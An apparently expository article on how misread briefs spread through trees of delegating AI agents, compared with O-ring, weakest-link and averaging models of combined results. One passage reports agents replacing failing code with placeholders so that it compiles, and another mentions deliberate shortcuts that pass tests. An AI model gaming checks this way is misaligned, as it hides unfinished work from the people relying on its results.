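# Weakest-link and averaging rules for combining subtask results in delegation trees

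## What is a delegation tree, and what is an interpretive error?

A delegation tree is an arrangement of AI agents in which one agent splits a job among several others, which may split their shares again. The results pass back up the tree until the first agent puts them together. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers use delegation trees for jobs too large for one agent, such as research reports and big pieces of software. At every split, the agent above writes a brief describing what it wants, and the agent below can misinterpret it. How much a misinterpretation damages the final product depends on the size and shape of the tree and on the rule for combining the partial results.

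Suppose a person asks an AI manager for a report on the market for a company's accounting software. The manager asks one subagent to estimate the size of the market, a second to describe the competitors, a third to compare prices, and a fourth to find out what customers want. The fourth takes "customers" to mean former customers, so it reads cancellation surveys and complaint forums and sends back a careful, well-sourced account of why people leave. Nothing in the account is false, but the manager wanted to know what current customers want. Unless the manager notices the difference, the report will contain a chapter about former customers instead.

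Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a real case of the same kind. The lead agent at first gave subagents briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The brief allowed either interpretation. Anthropic responded by lengthening the briefs to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

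Such jobs can be very large. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The job covered 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and took 11 days. One engineer supervised about 50 workflows, each a loop that assigned tasks to copies of Anthropic's model Claude. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, 16 in each of four workflows. The figures are Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

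### Counting agents and handoffs

In a handoff, a parent agent gives one brief to one child agent. A manager that briefs four subagents makes four handoffs, even if the briefs share most of their wording. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models manage other models, lists what a parent chooses when it creates a child: a role, an underlying model, a set of tools, and a local context or subtask prompt. The brief consists of the role and the prompt, which convey the meaning.

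The fan-out, b, is the number of children each parent delegates to. The depth, d, is the number of handoffs between the top agent and a leaf, and a leaf is an agent that does a subtask itself. The market report has b = 4 and d = 1. Many real systems stop at that depth. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the subagents have no tool for delegating any further. The software company Cursor has gone deeper: Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, described a root planner that hands slices of a project to subplanners, which can create subplanners of their own, with workers at the bottom. (Lin uses "handoff" for the report that a worker sends back up. Here the word always means the brief going down.)

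The main reason to add layers is that a parent has to read what its children send back, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) limits a parent to combining at most W/m messages, where W is the size of the window and m is the length of each message. With a window of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reports of 10,000 tokens, one parent can combine reports from 20 children. A second layer raises the limit to 400 leaves.

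In a uniform tree, where every parent has b children and every leaf lies at depth d, the number of leaves is

L = b^d

and the number of handoffs is

E = b + b² + … + b^d = b(L − 1)/(b − 1).

Liu and colleagues use the same count. Real trees are less regular, since a planner splits a hard piece more finely than an easy one, but a uniform tree keeps the arithmetic simple. The tree used throughout has b = 4 and d = 3. The top agent briefs 4 children, they brief 16 more agents, and those brief the 64 leaves, for a total of 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 handoffs. Of the 85 agents, 21 only split work and combine results. Sumner also used 64 simultaneous agents, but in 16 teams, each with one agent fixing code, two reviewing it and one applying the corrections.

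### Wrong brief, or wrong work

An interpretive error occurs when a child does its work correctly but interprets the brief in a way the parent did not intend. The subagent that studied former customers made this kind of error. In an execution error, the child understands the brief but does the work badly, for example by copying a competitor's market share from the wrong row of a table.

Sumner's account contains both interpretive and execution errors. Once the agents had translated the files, he wanted all the "crates", Rust's packages of code, to compile, meaning that the compiler should accept them without errors. Claude interpreted this as an instruction to "stub out" the functions that had errors, replacing working code with placeholders. Such code compiles but doesn't do its job. The execution errors came from translation. In one place, the Zig original had a necessary step inside an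 assertion, a line that checks whether some condition holds. Zig runs that line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves the almost identical line out of the release version, so the step was lost. The agent had tried to make a faithful copy, as the brief asked. Sumner counted 19 known regressions (things that worked before the move and then broke), most of them from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently.

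A reviewer can catch an execution error by comparing the work with the brief, but may miss an interpretive error this way. The work matches the brief as the child read it, and a reviewer who has only the brief may read it the same way. A rough way to tell the two errors apart is to ask whether a clearer brief would have changed the work. With a clearer brief, the market researcher would have gone to other people, but the translator would have learned nothing new about assertions.

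The definition applies whether the parent wrote carelessly or the child read carelessly. It also covers partial misunderstandings. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether a user's restrictions survive delegation, describes handoffs in which the goal arrives intact but a limit on how to pursue it weakens and then disappears, even without an attacker. A child that pursues the right goal without that limit is following a meaning its parent did not intend.

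Information can also be lost on the way back up the tree, which is a separate problem. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search systems, a parent told its child to get GDP growth figures from the World Bank's website. The child understood its brief correctly, but the site's policy against robots kept it out. It did not report this, and the parent kept sending requests that hit the same obstacle.

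### A misread brief passes down the tree

When an agent that has misread its brief delegates, it writes the new briefs from its own understanding, so its children inherit the mistake even if they read their briefs correctly. Suppose the customer researcher in the market report heads one of the four branches of the running example's tree. It mistakenly briefs four children on former customers in four regions, and each child briefs four more agents on particular industries. Even if all 20 agents below the researcher understand their briefs perfectly, the 16 leaves will study the wrong people.

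The agents below are badly placed to notice a misreading, since they usually have nothing to compare the brief with. In the experiments in *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of safety risks in delegation, the subordinate agent sees only the instruction its principal wrote, not the original task or the principal's reasoning. The subagents in *SearchSwarm* likewise start in a fresh context, without knowing what the main agent has already found, and Lin describes workers that know nothing of the larger system. Developers have good reasons for this separation, because it keeps each agent's limited attention on its own subtask, but it also means that a leaf two levels below a misreading cannot see that anything went wrong.

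How much of the tree a misreading reaches depends on where it happens:

| Level of the handoff | Handoffs at this level | Leaves that inherit one misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Top agent to its children | 4 | 16 |
| Second level | 16 | 4 |
| Third level, to the leaves | 64 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row multiply to 64. If all handoffs are equally likely to be misread, misreadings at each level therefore affect the same total number of leaves on average. About three in four misreadings happen at the bottom level (64 of the 84 handoffs), and each affects a single leaf. Fewer than one in twenty happen at the top, but each of those affects a quarter of the leaves.

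### The baseline model

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, a second article on Cursor's systems, Lin compared a tree of agents to a compiler, which also turns a high-level description into executable steps. Lin wrote that a compiler preserves meaning at every step, whereas every step of the swarm is probabilistic. In the simplest model of such a process, each child misreads its brief with the same probability ε, independently of the others, and nobody corrects a misreading.

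A leaf then works to the intended meaning only if every handoff on its path succeeds, which has probability (1 − ε)^d in a tree of depth d. With ε at 1 per cent and d = 3, this is 0.99³, or about 97 per cent, so on average about 1.9 of the 64 leaves inherit or commit a misreading in each run. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) also assumes that handoffs fail independently, with a single rate per brief, when it estimates how often briefs go wrong in recorded runs of multi-agent systems. The chance that at least one handoff in the tree fails can be calculated from the same assumption.

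The model also assumes that a second misreading on a path does not undo the first. Liu and colleagues assume the opposite for messages that travel up their trees. Each message is a one-bit vote for or against, and each edge may flip it, so a second flip restores the original. That is reasonable for votes, but a brief can be misread in many ways. If a parent misreads "current customers" as "former customers", a child that misreads the phrase again is unlikely to restore the original by chance.

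None of the three assumptions holds exactly. Using the same ε for every handoff ignores differences between levels. Cursor gives the planning to its strongest models, and Lin thinks that once such a planner has turned an ambiguous goal into detailed, explicit instructions, cheaper models only need to follow them. If so, ε is lower near the leaves than near the top, where a misreading does the most damage.

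Independence is the most doubtful of the three. Copies of one model with similar prompts tend to make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues represent this with a correlation ρ. With probability ρ, the children of one parent all succeed or fail together, and otherwise they err independently. The baseline model sets ρ to zero. Sumner's episode with the placeholders suggests a value well above zero, since one edit to the prompt ended the behaviour within a few hours, which would be unlikely if dozens of agents had made unrelated mistakes. If agents share a tendency to misread "customers" in one direction, the chance of error at each handoff stays the same but the errors cluster, which has opposite effects under the two combining rules.

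The model does not include corrections such as that prompt edit. Sumner gave every agent that wrote code at least two others whose only task was to find fault with the code, and he spent most of the 11 days reading outputs and changing the instructions. Cursor's swarm also has reviewers, and Lin suspects that they contributed a good deal to the quality of its results. The baseline ε is the error rate before anyone checks. A tree with good review behaves like one with a smaller ε, as long as the reviewers know what the parent meant.

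The model does not cover deliberate deviation. An agent that understands its brief but does something else, perhaps because a shortcut will pass the tests, is not misreading anything, and there is no reason to expect its departures to be random. Observers can find it hard to tell the two apart, because a placeholder function looks the same whether the agent misunderstood the request or took the easy way out. The description of Sumner's case as one of interpretation is his own.

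### The human's brief to the top agent

The 84 handoffs do not include the person's brief to the top agent, which has no siblings. If the top agent takes "the market for accounting software" to mean the market for accountants' services, all 64 leaves inherit the mistake. Neither averaging nor any other rule for combining results can dilute it, because every result is about the wrong market. If the top agent misreads the brief 5 per cent of the time and nobody catches it, the tree delivers what the person wanted at most 95 per cent of the time, even if the rest of the tree makes no mistakes.

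Cursor ran into this problem while its agents were building a web browser. The first instructions included phrases such as "spec implementation", and the agents put a lot of work into obscure features. The first version's architecture also could not be extended into a full browser, which Lin blamed on the initial specification. He says that a system with far more time and computing power amplifies everything, including unclear instructions. The instructions for a later run named the software libraries the agents must not use, which fixed a related problem.

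The baseline model assumes that the top agent understands the job correctly and counts interpretive errors only among the agents below it. The damage from these errors depends on how the subtask results combine. Under a weakest-link rule, one failed subtask spoils the whole product. Under an averaging rule, the product's quality is the mean or the sum of the subtask results, so independent errors partly cancel, whether the subtasks are different parts of the job or repeated attempts at the same part.

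## When does one failed subtask spoil the whole product?

A failed subtask spoils the whole product when nothing else in the product can make up for it. The standard economic model of such work comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). Kremer named it after the rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because NASA launched it at a temperature that made the O-rings malfunction. Kremer also notes that clothes with slight imperfections sell at half price, and that a company can fail through bad marketing even if its design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent.

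### Kremer's formula

In the model, a firm carries out n tasks, with one worker on each. Its expected output is

E(y) = k^α (q₁ q₂ … qₙ) n B.

Here y is output and E(y) is its average over many runs. The firm has k units of capital, such as machinery, and the exponent α sets how strongly output responds to capital. B is the output per worker when the firm has one unit of capital and everyone does their task perfectly. Worker i's quality, qᵢ, is the share of its maximum value that the product keeps on average when that worker does the task. With one unit of capital, the firm can make at most nB, and its expected output is nB multiplied by all the q's.

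With 64 tasks, the number of leaves in the running example, a firm can expect 0.95^64, or about 3.8 per cent, of its maximum output if every q is 0.95. If every q is 0.99, it can expect about 53 per cent. Raising quality by four percentage points therefore raises expected output about fourteenfold. Kremer used this effect to help explain why rich countries produce so much more per person than poor ones. His evidence is indirect. He lists patterns that fit the model, such as secretaries earning more at investment banks than at retail banks, but he accepts that each may have other causes.

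The formula multiplies averages, which is correct only if the workers' mistakes are independent, as Kremer assumes. If 64 workers each failed outright 5 per cent of the time, always on the same occasions, the firm would get full output 95 per cent of the time. Leaves of a delegation tree share the misreadings they inherit, so the baseline model requires multiplying the success rates of the handoffs instead.

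Engineers arrived at the same rule half a century earlier. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the first ten of Germany's V-1 missiles reportedly either exploded on the launching pad or fell into the English Channel, although the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician who advised the project, worked out that when a system needs all of its components, its reliability is the product of theirs. A missile with many parts can therefore be unreliable even if each part is good.

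Kremer's n is higher for a car than for a bicycle because more can go wrong with a car. Dividing the same work more finely does not necessarily raise n. Kremer sees no reason why mistakes should become more likely if one worker puts on the bolt and another puts on the nut. Similarly, a waiter with a q of 0.97 could be counted as doing three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the payment), each with a q of about 0.99. In a delegation tree, however, dividing a job among more agents adds chances for error, because it takes more briefs and an agent can misread any of them.

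A more complicated product is riskier to make, so it has to be worth more. When firms in the model can choose the number of tasks, n, they add tasks until one more would raise the value of output per task by only a fraction −ln q. That fraction is about 5 per cent if q is 0.95 and 1 per cent if q is 0.99, so firms with more reliable workers make more complicated products.

### Three workers with the same average

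Kremer points out that a q of 0.95 can describe very different workers. One does the task perfectly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless. Another always does it slightly imperfectly, so the product keeps 95 per cent of its value. A third has even odds of doing it perfectly or making a mistake that reduces the product's value to 90 per cent.

A firm with 64 workers of any one kind makes a product worth 3.8 per cent of the maximum on average, but the risk varies greatly with the kind of worker. Hit-or-miss workers make a perfect product about once in 27 attempts and a worthless one the rest of the time. Steady workers make a product worth 3.8 per cent of the maximum every time. About 32 of the uneven workers make the small mistake in a typical run, and the product is worth between 2.3 and 5.2 per cent of the maximum in roughly three runs out of four.

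Kremer can ignore these differences because his firms care only about the average and can repeat the process as often as they like. Someone who commissions a single market report gets only one result, so the differences matter. Some people would gamble on a one-in-27 chance of a perfect report, but nobody would want a report that was certain to be very poor.

An interpretive error can destroy all of a subtask's value or only part of it. The researcher who studied former customers failed outright, because the chapter does not answer the manager's question. A child that keeps the goal but loses a limit on how to pursue it, as in *MasDrift*, may still return work worth most of its full value. The error rate ε therefore has to be combined with a separate estimate of how much value a misreading destroys.

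### All-or-nothing, product and minimum

People use "weakest link" for at least three rules. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the product has its full value if every subtask meets some standard, and no value otherwise. Under Kremer's product rule, the qualities of the subtasks multiply. Under the minimum rule, the product is exactly as good as its worst subtask.

The minimum rule comes from the economics of public goods, things that a whole community shares. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, used the name "weakest-link" for cases in which everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. He imagined a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a dyke against the sea, which will come in where the dyke is lowest. In *From weakest-link to best-shot: Correction* (1985), Hirshleifer wrote the rule as

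X = min(x₁, x₂, …, x_I),

where xᵢ is the contribution of person i in a community of I people and X is the amount that everyone gets. He also mentioned weighted rules that lie between the minimum and the sum.

Hirshleifer's best-shot rule replaces the minimum with the maximum, and applies when a community needs only one success and anyone's effort might produce it. In a delegation tree, a parent that gives several children the same problem and keeps only the best answer follows this rule. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the weakest-link and best-shot rules, along with a "total effort" rule that adds up everyone's effort, to the reliability of systems that depend on many people. Both economists studied how much effort people choose to make when they can rely on others. Agents that misread a brief by chance haven't chosen how much effort to make, so only the formulas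 apply to these errors.

The expected value of a product with 64 subtasks, as a share of its maximum, depends on the rule and on the kind of worker:

| Each subtask is done by | All-or-nothing | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hit-or-miss worker (perfect 95% of the time, otherwise worthless) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| A steady worker (always 95%) | 100% if the standard is 95% or lower, otherwise 0 | 3.8% | 95% |
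| An uneven worker (perfect or 90%, with even odds) | 100% if the standard is 90% or lower, otherwise almost 0 | 3.8% | 90% |

When each subtask either succeeds or fails completely, the product and minimum rules give the same result, because a single zero makes both the product and the minimum zero. The results differ when subtasks can partly succeed. The product then reflects all 64 small shortfalls, while the minimum reflects only the largest. Calling a job "weakest-link" therefore implies that one complete failure ruins it, but doesn't specify whether 64 slightly flawed parts make a slightly flawed whole or a nearly worthless one. Improving any subtask raises the product, but only improving the worst one raises the minimum.

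According to a textbook passage on the website Technocrazed, which cites a book by Bazovsky, the V-1's designers at first assumed that the missile would be as reliable as its least reliable component. That was too optimistic, because the stronger components sometimes failed when the weakest one worked. The designers next tried the average of the components' reliabilities, which was even further off, before multiplying them. Their first mistake was to take the minimum of the components' success rates instead of the minimum of their results. If 64 independent components each work 95 per cent of the time, the lowest success rate is 95 per cent, but all 64 work together only 3.8 per cent of the time.

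### Why good workers belong together

Under Kremer's formula, improving one worker raises output more when the other workers are better. Expected output rises with qᵢ at a rate of k^α nB times the product of the other workers' q values. Economists call this a positive cross derivative. Suppose a firm replaces a worker whose q is 0.95 with one whose q is 0.99. If the other 63 workers each have a q of 0.95, expected output rises by 0.16 percentage points of the maximum. If they each have a q of 0.99, it rises by 2.1 points.

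Firms that already have good workers will therefore pay the most for another one, so workers of similar skill end up together. This is also the most productive arrangement. Suppose two firms have two tasks each, and there are four workers, two with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.6. If the workers are sorted by quality, the firms' expected shares are 0.81 and 0.36, for a total of 1.17. If each firm hires one worker of each quality, the total is 1.08.

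The same effect makes bottlenecks damaging. In Kremer's example, if worker quality halved in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output would fall by 75 per cent, and so would the benefit of improving any other task. Likewise, a developer who improves half the agents in a product-rule tree will see little of the benefit while the other half keep failing.

Kremer's sorting result assumes that output is equally sensitive to quality in every task, so Cursor's practice of pairing strong planners with cheaper workers doesn't necessarily breach this advice. An earlier version of his paper covers firms with two kinds of work: managerial and professional tasks, whose qualities multiply, and unskilled tasks, in which skill is unimportant. Cursor's arrangement is closer to this case if Lin is right that the cheaper models only need to follow detailed instructions.

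Sorting by skill is also weak evidence that small flaws compound steeply. Kremer shows that workers would still sort this way if output were the product of the qualities raised to a power smaller than 1/n. With 64 steady workers and a power just below 1/64, output would be about 95 per cent of the maximum instead of 3.8 per cent. The cross derivative would still be positive, and a complete failure in one task would still reduce output to zero.

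Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within one production line, so two mediocre chefs, copywriters or quarterbacks do not equal one good one. He makes an exception for backups, such as a second pilot who takes over if the first fails. A backup is most useful when the first pilot is unreliable, so the cross derivative of output with respect to the two pilots' quality becomes negative. For the same reason, replicas of an AI agent may be able to substitute for a better agent.

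### Catching a defect before the next stage

So far all the tasks happen at once, and the firm discovers a failure only in the finished product. Kremer also describes production in stages, where workers who notice a defect stop working on the item. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would paint the face and hands only if the rest was acceptable.

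In this variant, each stage uses one item from the previous stage and one unit of labour. A worker of skill q improves the item with probability q and otherwise destroys it, so all workers are of the hit-or-miss kind. An item that must pass 64 stages at 95 per cent each still has only a 3.8 per cent chance of reaching the end, but failed items use less labour. Without detection, the firm performs all 64 tasks on every item, or about 1,700 tasks per good product. With detection, it performs an average of about 19 tasks per item, or about 510 per good product.

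The best workers belong at the late stages, because an item contains more work, and is worth more, the further it has come. Write pᵢ for the price of an item that has completed stage i. Suppose a weaker worker, with skill qᵢ, is at the later stage i, and a stronger one, with skill qⱼ, is at the earlier stage j. If they change places, their combined income rises by

(pᵢ − pⱼ)(qⱼ − qᵢ),

and both brackets are positive. A two-stage example gives the saving in labour. With skills of 0.5 and 0.9, the firm needs 222 attempts at the first stage to get 100 finished goods, whichever worker goes first. The second stage then takes 111 attempts if the better worker does it and 200 if the weaker one does.

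The late stages of a delegation tree are where parents combine their children's results. A mistake by the top agent at that point can waste the work of all 84 agents below it. This is a reason to use a strong model there, as is the influence of its briefs on the agents below. Early detection is harder to copy, because a parent saves work only if it notices that a result is defective. When a child misreads a brief, the parent that wrote it is better placed to notice than a separate reviewer, because it can compare the result with what it meant.

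### Chains of AI steps with one check at the end

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, apply this idea to firms that use AI. In their model, a firm must complete every step in a fixed sequence to make a product. A worker can do a step by hand or let an AI do it and check the result. The AI can also do several consecutive steps while the worker checks only the last result. Demirer and colleagues call this an AI chain. For example, a data scientist might let an AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then read only the report.

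A chain succeeds only if every step in it succeeds. Demirer and colleagues assume that the steps fail independently, so the chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, as in Kremer's model with hit-or-miss workers. The difference is that the worker runs the whole chain again after a failure. If one check takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qᵣ, the expected time is

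t / (q₁ q₂ … qᵣ).

The firm always gets a finished product in the end, and unreliable steps cost it time.

Long chains can be worthwhile even when they usually fail. One of the paper's examples has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm picks the faster method for each step separately, it does steps 1 and 2 by hand and step 3 with AI, which takes 35.4 units of time in total. If the AI does all three steps as a chain, it succeeds only about 26 per cent of the time and needs almost four attempts on average. But each attempt takes only 4 units of time to check, so the total is 15.6. The firm therefore does best to give the AI all three steps, including step 2, at which the AI fails 70 per cent of the time.

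This result depends on three favourable assumptions: the AI's work is free, checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step, and the worker recognises every failure. Demirer and colleagues say their mechanism would still hold if each step added a small enough cost. The last assumption is less likely to hold when the error is one of interpretation. If the checker has forgotten which customers the firm asked about, a well-written report on former customers will pass, and nobody will run the chain again.

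In the same model, whether AI is worth using depends on where the steps it does well fall in the sequence. Suppose a step takes 8 units by hand and 6 to check, and the AI succeeds at it 70 per cent of the time. Alone, the step takes 8.6 units with AI, so the worker does it by hand. Two such steps in a row take 12.2 units as an AI chain, compared with 16 by hand. If harder steps separate them, the firm in the paper's example doesn't use AI.

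Improvements in AI can therefore have little effect for a while and then a large one. In an example with one easy and one hard step, Demirer and colleagues measure the AI's general quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm does both steps by hand. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it gives the AI only the easy step, and above that it chains the two. The benefit of a further small improvement jumps at both thresholds. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, also find that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles, but for a different reason. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker who no longer has to do one task has more time for the others.

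To test their predictions, Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of the tasks in each occupation with Anthropic's data on the tasks for which people use Claude. The database does not give the order of the tasks, so they had a language model supply it. They also used a catalogue of business processes in which practitioners had recorded the order. Unbroken sequences of AI-run steps averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are small but higher than random shuffling would produce.

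Within occupations, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to perform a step if it also performed the step next to it. The difference shrank to between 4 and 6 points when Demirer and colleagues compared similar occupations or similar kinds of task. Business processes with scattered AI-suitable steps used AI less, but there was no clear result for occupations. Demirer and colleagues describe these findings as associations, not causal effects. The data do not show whether anyone checked the work between two neighbouring AI steps, so some of the runs may not be chains in the model's sense. The study also did not measure how often real chains fail.

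## When do subtask errors cancel out?

Subtask errors cancel out when they arise independently and some push the combined result up while others push it down. Suppose two agents each estimate half the cost of renovating an office, and each estimate is equally likely to be £1,000 too high or £1,000 too low. Half the time, one estimate is too high and the other too low, so the total is exactly right. Otherwise the total is £2,000 out, too high as often as too low.

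### Sums and means

The usual measure of a typical error is the standard deviation, σ. For errors that average zero, it is the square root of the average squared error. The average squared error itself is the variance. When two errors e₁ and e₂ add up, the square of their sum is

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂.

The last term is positive when the errors have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. If the errors are independent and each averages zero, this term also averages zero, which leaves the sum of the two variances. The sum of n such errors, each with variance σ², therefore has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. Dividing by n gives the standard deviation of the mean, σ/√n.

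Suppose 64 agents each estimate the cost of a different £10,000 part, with a typical error of £1,000, or 10 per cent. The parts cost £640,000 in total, and if the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is √64 × £1,000 = £8,000, or 1.25 per cent. If all 64 agents guess £1,000 too high, the total is £64,000 too high, which is still 10 per cent.

The total has a larger error in pounds than a typical part, but a smaller percentage error. The individual estimates don't improve, so a builder who orders materials for one room from that room's estimate still faces a 10 per cent error. Adding estimates also helps less and less, because halving the typical error of a mean takes four times as many.

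### Cancelling and diluting

Errors cannot cancel if they all lower quality. When 64 parts each fall 10 per cent short, their mean also falls 10 per cent short. The mean is still far better than the result of Kremer's O-ring rule, which multiplies the parts' qualities and would keep 0.9^64, or about 0.1 per cent, of the full value.

Under the averaging rule, one worthless part among 64 lowers the product's value by 1/64, or 1.6 per cent, whereas under the weakest-link rule it makes the whole product worthless. But a job with more parts also tends to have more failures. If each part fails outright 5 per cent of the time, the product loses 5 per cent of its value on average, whether it has 4 parts or 64. Extra parts only make the loss more predictable. The product's value typically varies by 11 percentage points around its average with 4 parts, and by 2.7 points with 64.

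Kremer's hit-or-miss, steady and uneven workers all have a q of 0.95, and products made by each kind would therefore be worth 95 per cent of the maximum on average. Someone who commissions a single report also has less reason to care which kind of worker produced it, since the value of a report by 64 hit-or-miss workers will rarely be far from that average.

A single formula covers both effects. If results have an average error of b and vary around it independently with standard deviation σ, the average squared error of their mean is

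b² + σ²/n.

Averaging more results reduces random error but not bias. Errors that can only lower quality always produce bias, and most interpretive errors in written work are of this kind. If one chapter of a market report describes former customers by mistake, no other chapter can make up for it by following its own brief more closely. Misreading a numerical question can make the answer too high or too low. One agent asked for the price of a program may include an optional training course, while another may leave out a compulsory support contract.

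### Parts and replicas

Errors that can be either too high or too low can cancel when a parent averages several answers to the same question, or when it adds up numbers from different parts of a job. In the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of group tasks, a task is "compensatory" if the group averages its members' estimates and "additive" if it sums their contributions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies this classification to language models.

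If four agents estimate the size of the same market, their average has half the typical error of a single estimate, but the parent has used four agents to get one number. In an additive job, errors can cancel without replicas, because the parent needs all the parts anyway. If one agent's estimate of the whole £640,000 renovation would also be 10 per cent out, splitting it into 64 parts improves accuracy as much as averaging 64 estimates of the whole. This assumes that agents make similar percentage errors on small and large parts, and that the errors are independent.

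Splitting a task into parts usually provides neither kind of cancellation. The market report has four parts (market size, competitors, prices and customers), and the manager gets one answer on each. The manager cannot average a market size with a price, and a good chapter on competitors contains no evidence about what current customers want. To get replicas, the manager must brief several agents on the same question. A tree with 64 leaves can cover either 64 parts once or 16 parts four times.

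### Products of estimates

Multiplying results is less dangerous when their errors can go in either direction. Suppose an agent estimates the size of a market by multiplying nine guesses, such as the number of companies, the share that buys accounting software and the number of licences each company needs. Each guess is equally likely to be double or half the true value. If all nine err in the same direction, the product is 2⁹ = 512 times too high or too low, but the chance of this is only 1 in 256. Usually, most of the doublings and halvings cancel out.

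Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the rule for sums applies. On a base-2 scale, a doubling adds 1 and a halving subtracts 1. Nine such errors have a typical sum of √9 = 3, so the product is typically out by a factor of 2³ = 8. It is within a factor of 2 of the truth about 49 per cent of the time, and within a factor of 8 about 82 per cent of the time. If n factors are each out by a factor of f in a random direction, their product is typically out by a factor of f^√n.

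In Kremer's formula, by contrast, no q can exceed 1, so the logarithms are all zero or negative and add up without cancelling. If 64 factors are each 5 per cent too high or too low at random, their product is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. If all 64 are 5 per cent too low, the product is about 1/27 of its correct value.

A parent that receives several such estimates should average their logarithms, which gives the geometric mean. In the example with nine guesses, the ordinary average of many attempts would be about 7.5 times too high, because an estimate 8 times too high pulls the average up much more than one 8 times too low pulls it down.

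### Votes on yes-or-no questions

Replicas that answer yes or no can vote. The French mathematician Condorcet published the standard result about such votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions: each voter has the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100 per cent.

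Suppose three agents independently check whether a competitor's software meets a security standard, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. With five agents, the figure is 94.2 per cent. But if each agent is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than relying on a single agent.

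A majority vote needs many voters to be reliable if each is barely better than chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority first exceeds 80 per cent reliability with 17 voters if each voter's probability of being correct, p, is 0.6, with 71 if p is 0.55 and with 1,771 if p is 0.51. Reducing the voters' advantage over chance to a tenth therefore raises the number needed about a hundredfold. This follows from the square root in the rule for means, because the share of correct votes among n voters fluctuates by roughly 0.5/√n, which has to be small compared with p − 0.5.

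### Galton's ox

The best-known measurement of averaging comes from a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed how much an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) analysed the 787 legible entries and reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds, 0.8 per cent above the true weight of 1,198 pounds.

Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found from Galton's working papers that Galton had made small copying errors. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the median guess was actually 1,208 pounds, which was 11 pounds too high. The mean guess was 1,197 pounds, correct to the nearest pound.

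The guesses had a standard deviation of 61.9 pounds, about 5 per cent of the ox's weight. If they were independent and had no shared bias, their mean would typically be off by 61.9/√787, or about 2.2 pounds. The actual error fits that prediction, though one competition cannot confirm it. The choice of average also mattered, because low guesses tended to miss by more than high ones, which pulled the mean below the median and, in this case, towards the truth.

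### A shared direction of error

A crowd's errors do not always cancel out. WUSF's *17,205 People Guessed The Weight Of A Cow. Here's How They Did* (2015) describes an online poll about a cow called Penelope, with about 22 times as many guesses as Galton had. The average guess was 1,287 pounds, which was 68 pounds, or 5 per cent, below her actual weight of 1,355. Even if individuals had typically missed by 500 pounds, independent errors with no shared bias would have put the average off by only about 4 pounds. Nearly all of the 68 pounds must therefore have come from a tendency to guess low, and more guesses with the same tendency would not have removed the error.

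Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that a crowd's mean or median is often only modestly better than a forecaster picked at random. Crowd wisdom may be famous partly because people notice and remember striking successes, such as Galton's ox, more than ordinary results.

Language models can have strong biases on individual questions. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) argues for taking the median of repeated answers from one model, because a person's repeated guesses can also show a wisdom-of-crowds effect and a model learns from the writing of many people. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested averaging on 529 rough-estimation questions with ten small open models. They took the geometric mean of up to 30 answers and capped each error at a factor of 1,000. A single answer was off by a factor of about 70 on average, and the mean of 30 answers by about 50.

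The formula b² + σ²/n explains why the improvement was so small. Each model's answers to a question clustered around its own wrong value, and this bias made up about 87 per cent of the squared error (measured in logarithms). Even averaging infinitely many answers from the same model could have removed only the other 13 per cent. Some models had almost no overall tendency to guess high or low across questions, but that did not reduce their bias on any particular question. The reference answers were implausible for about a quarter of the questions. When Fortuna and Bertalanič left those questions out, bias still accounted for 82 per cent of the squared error.

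### Correlated errors

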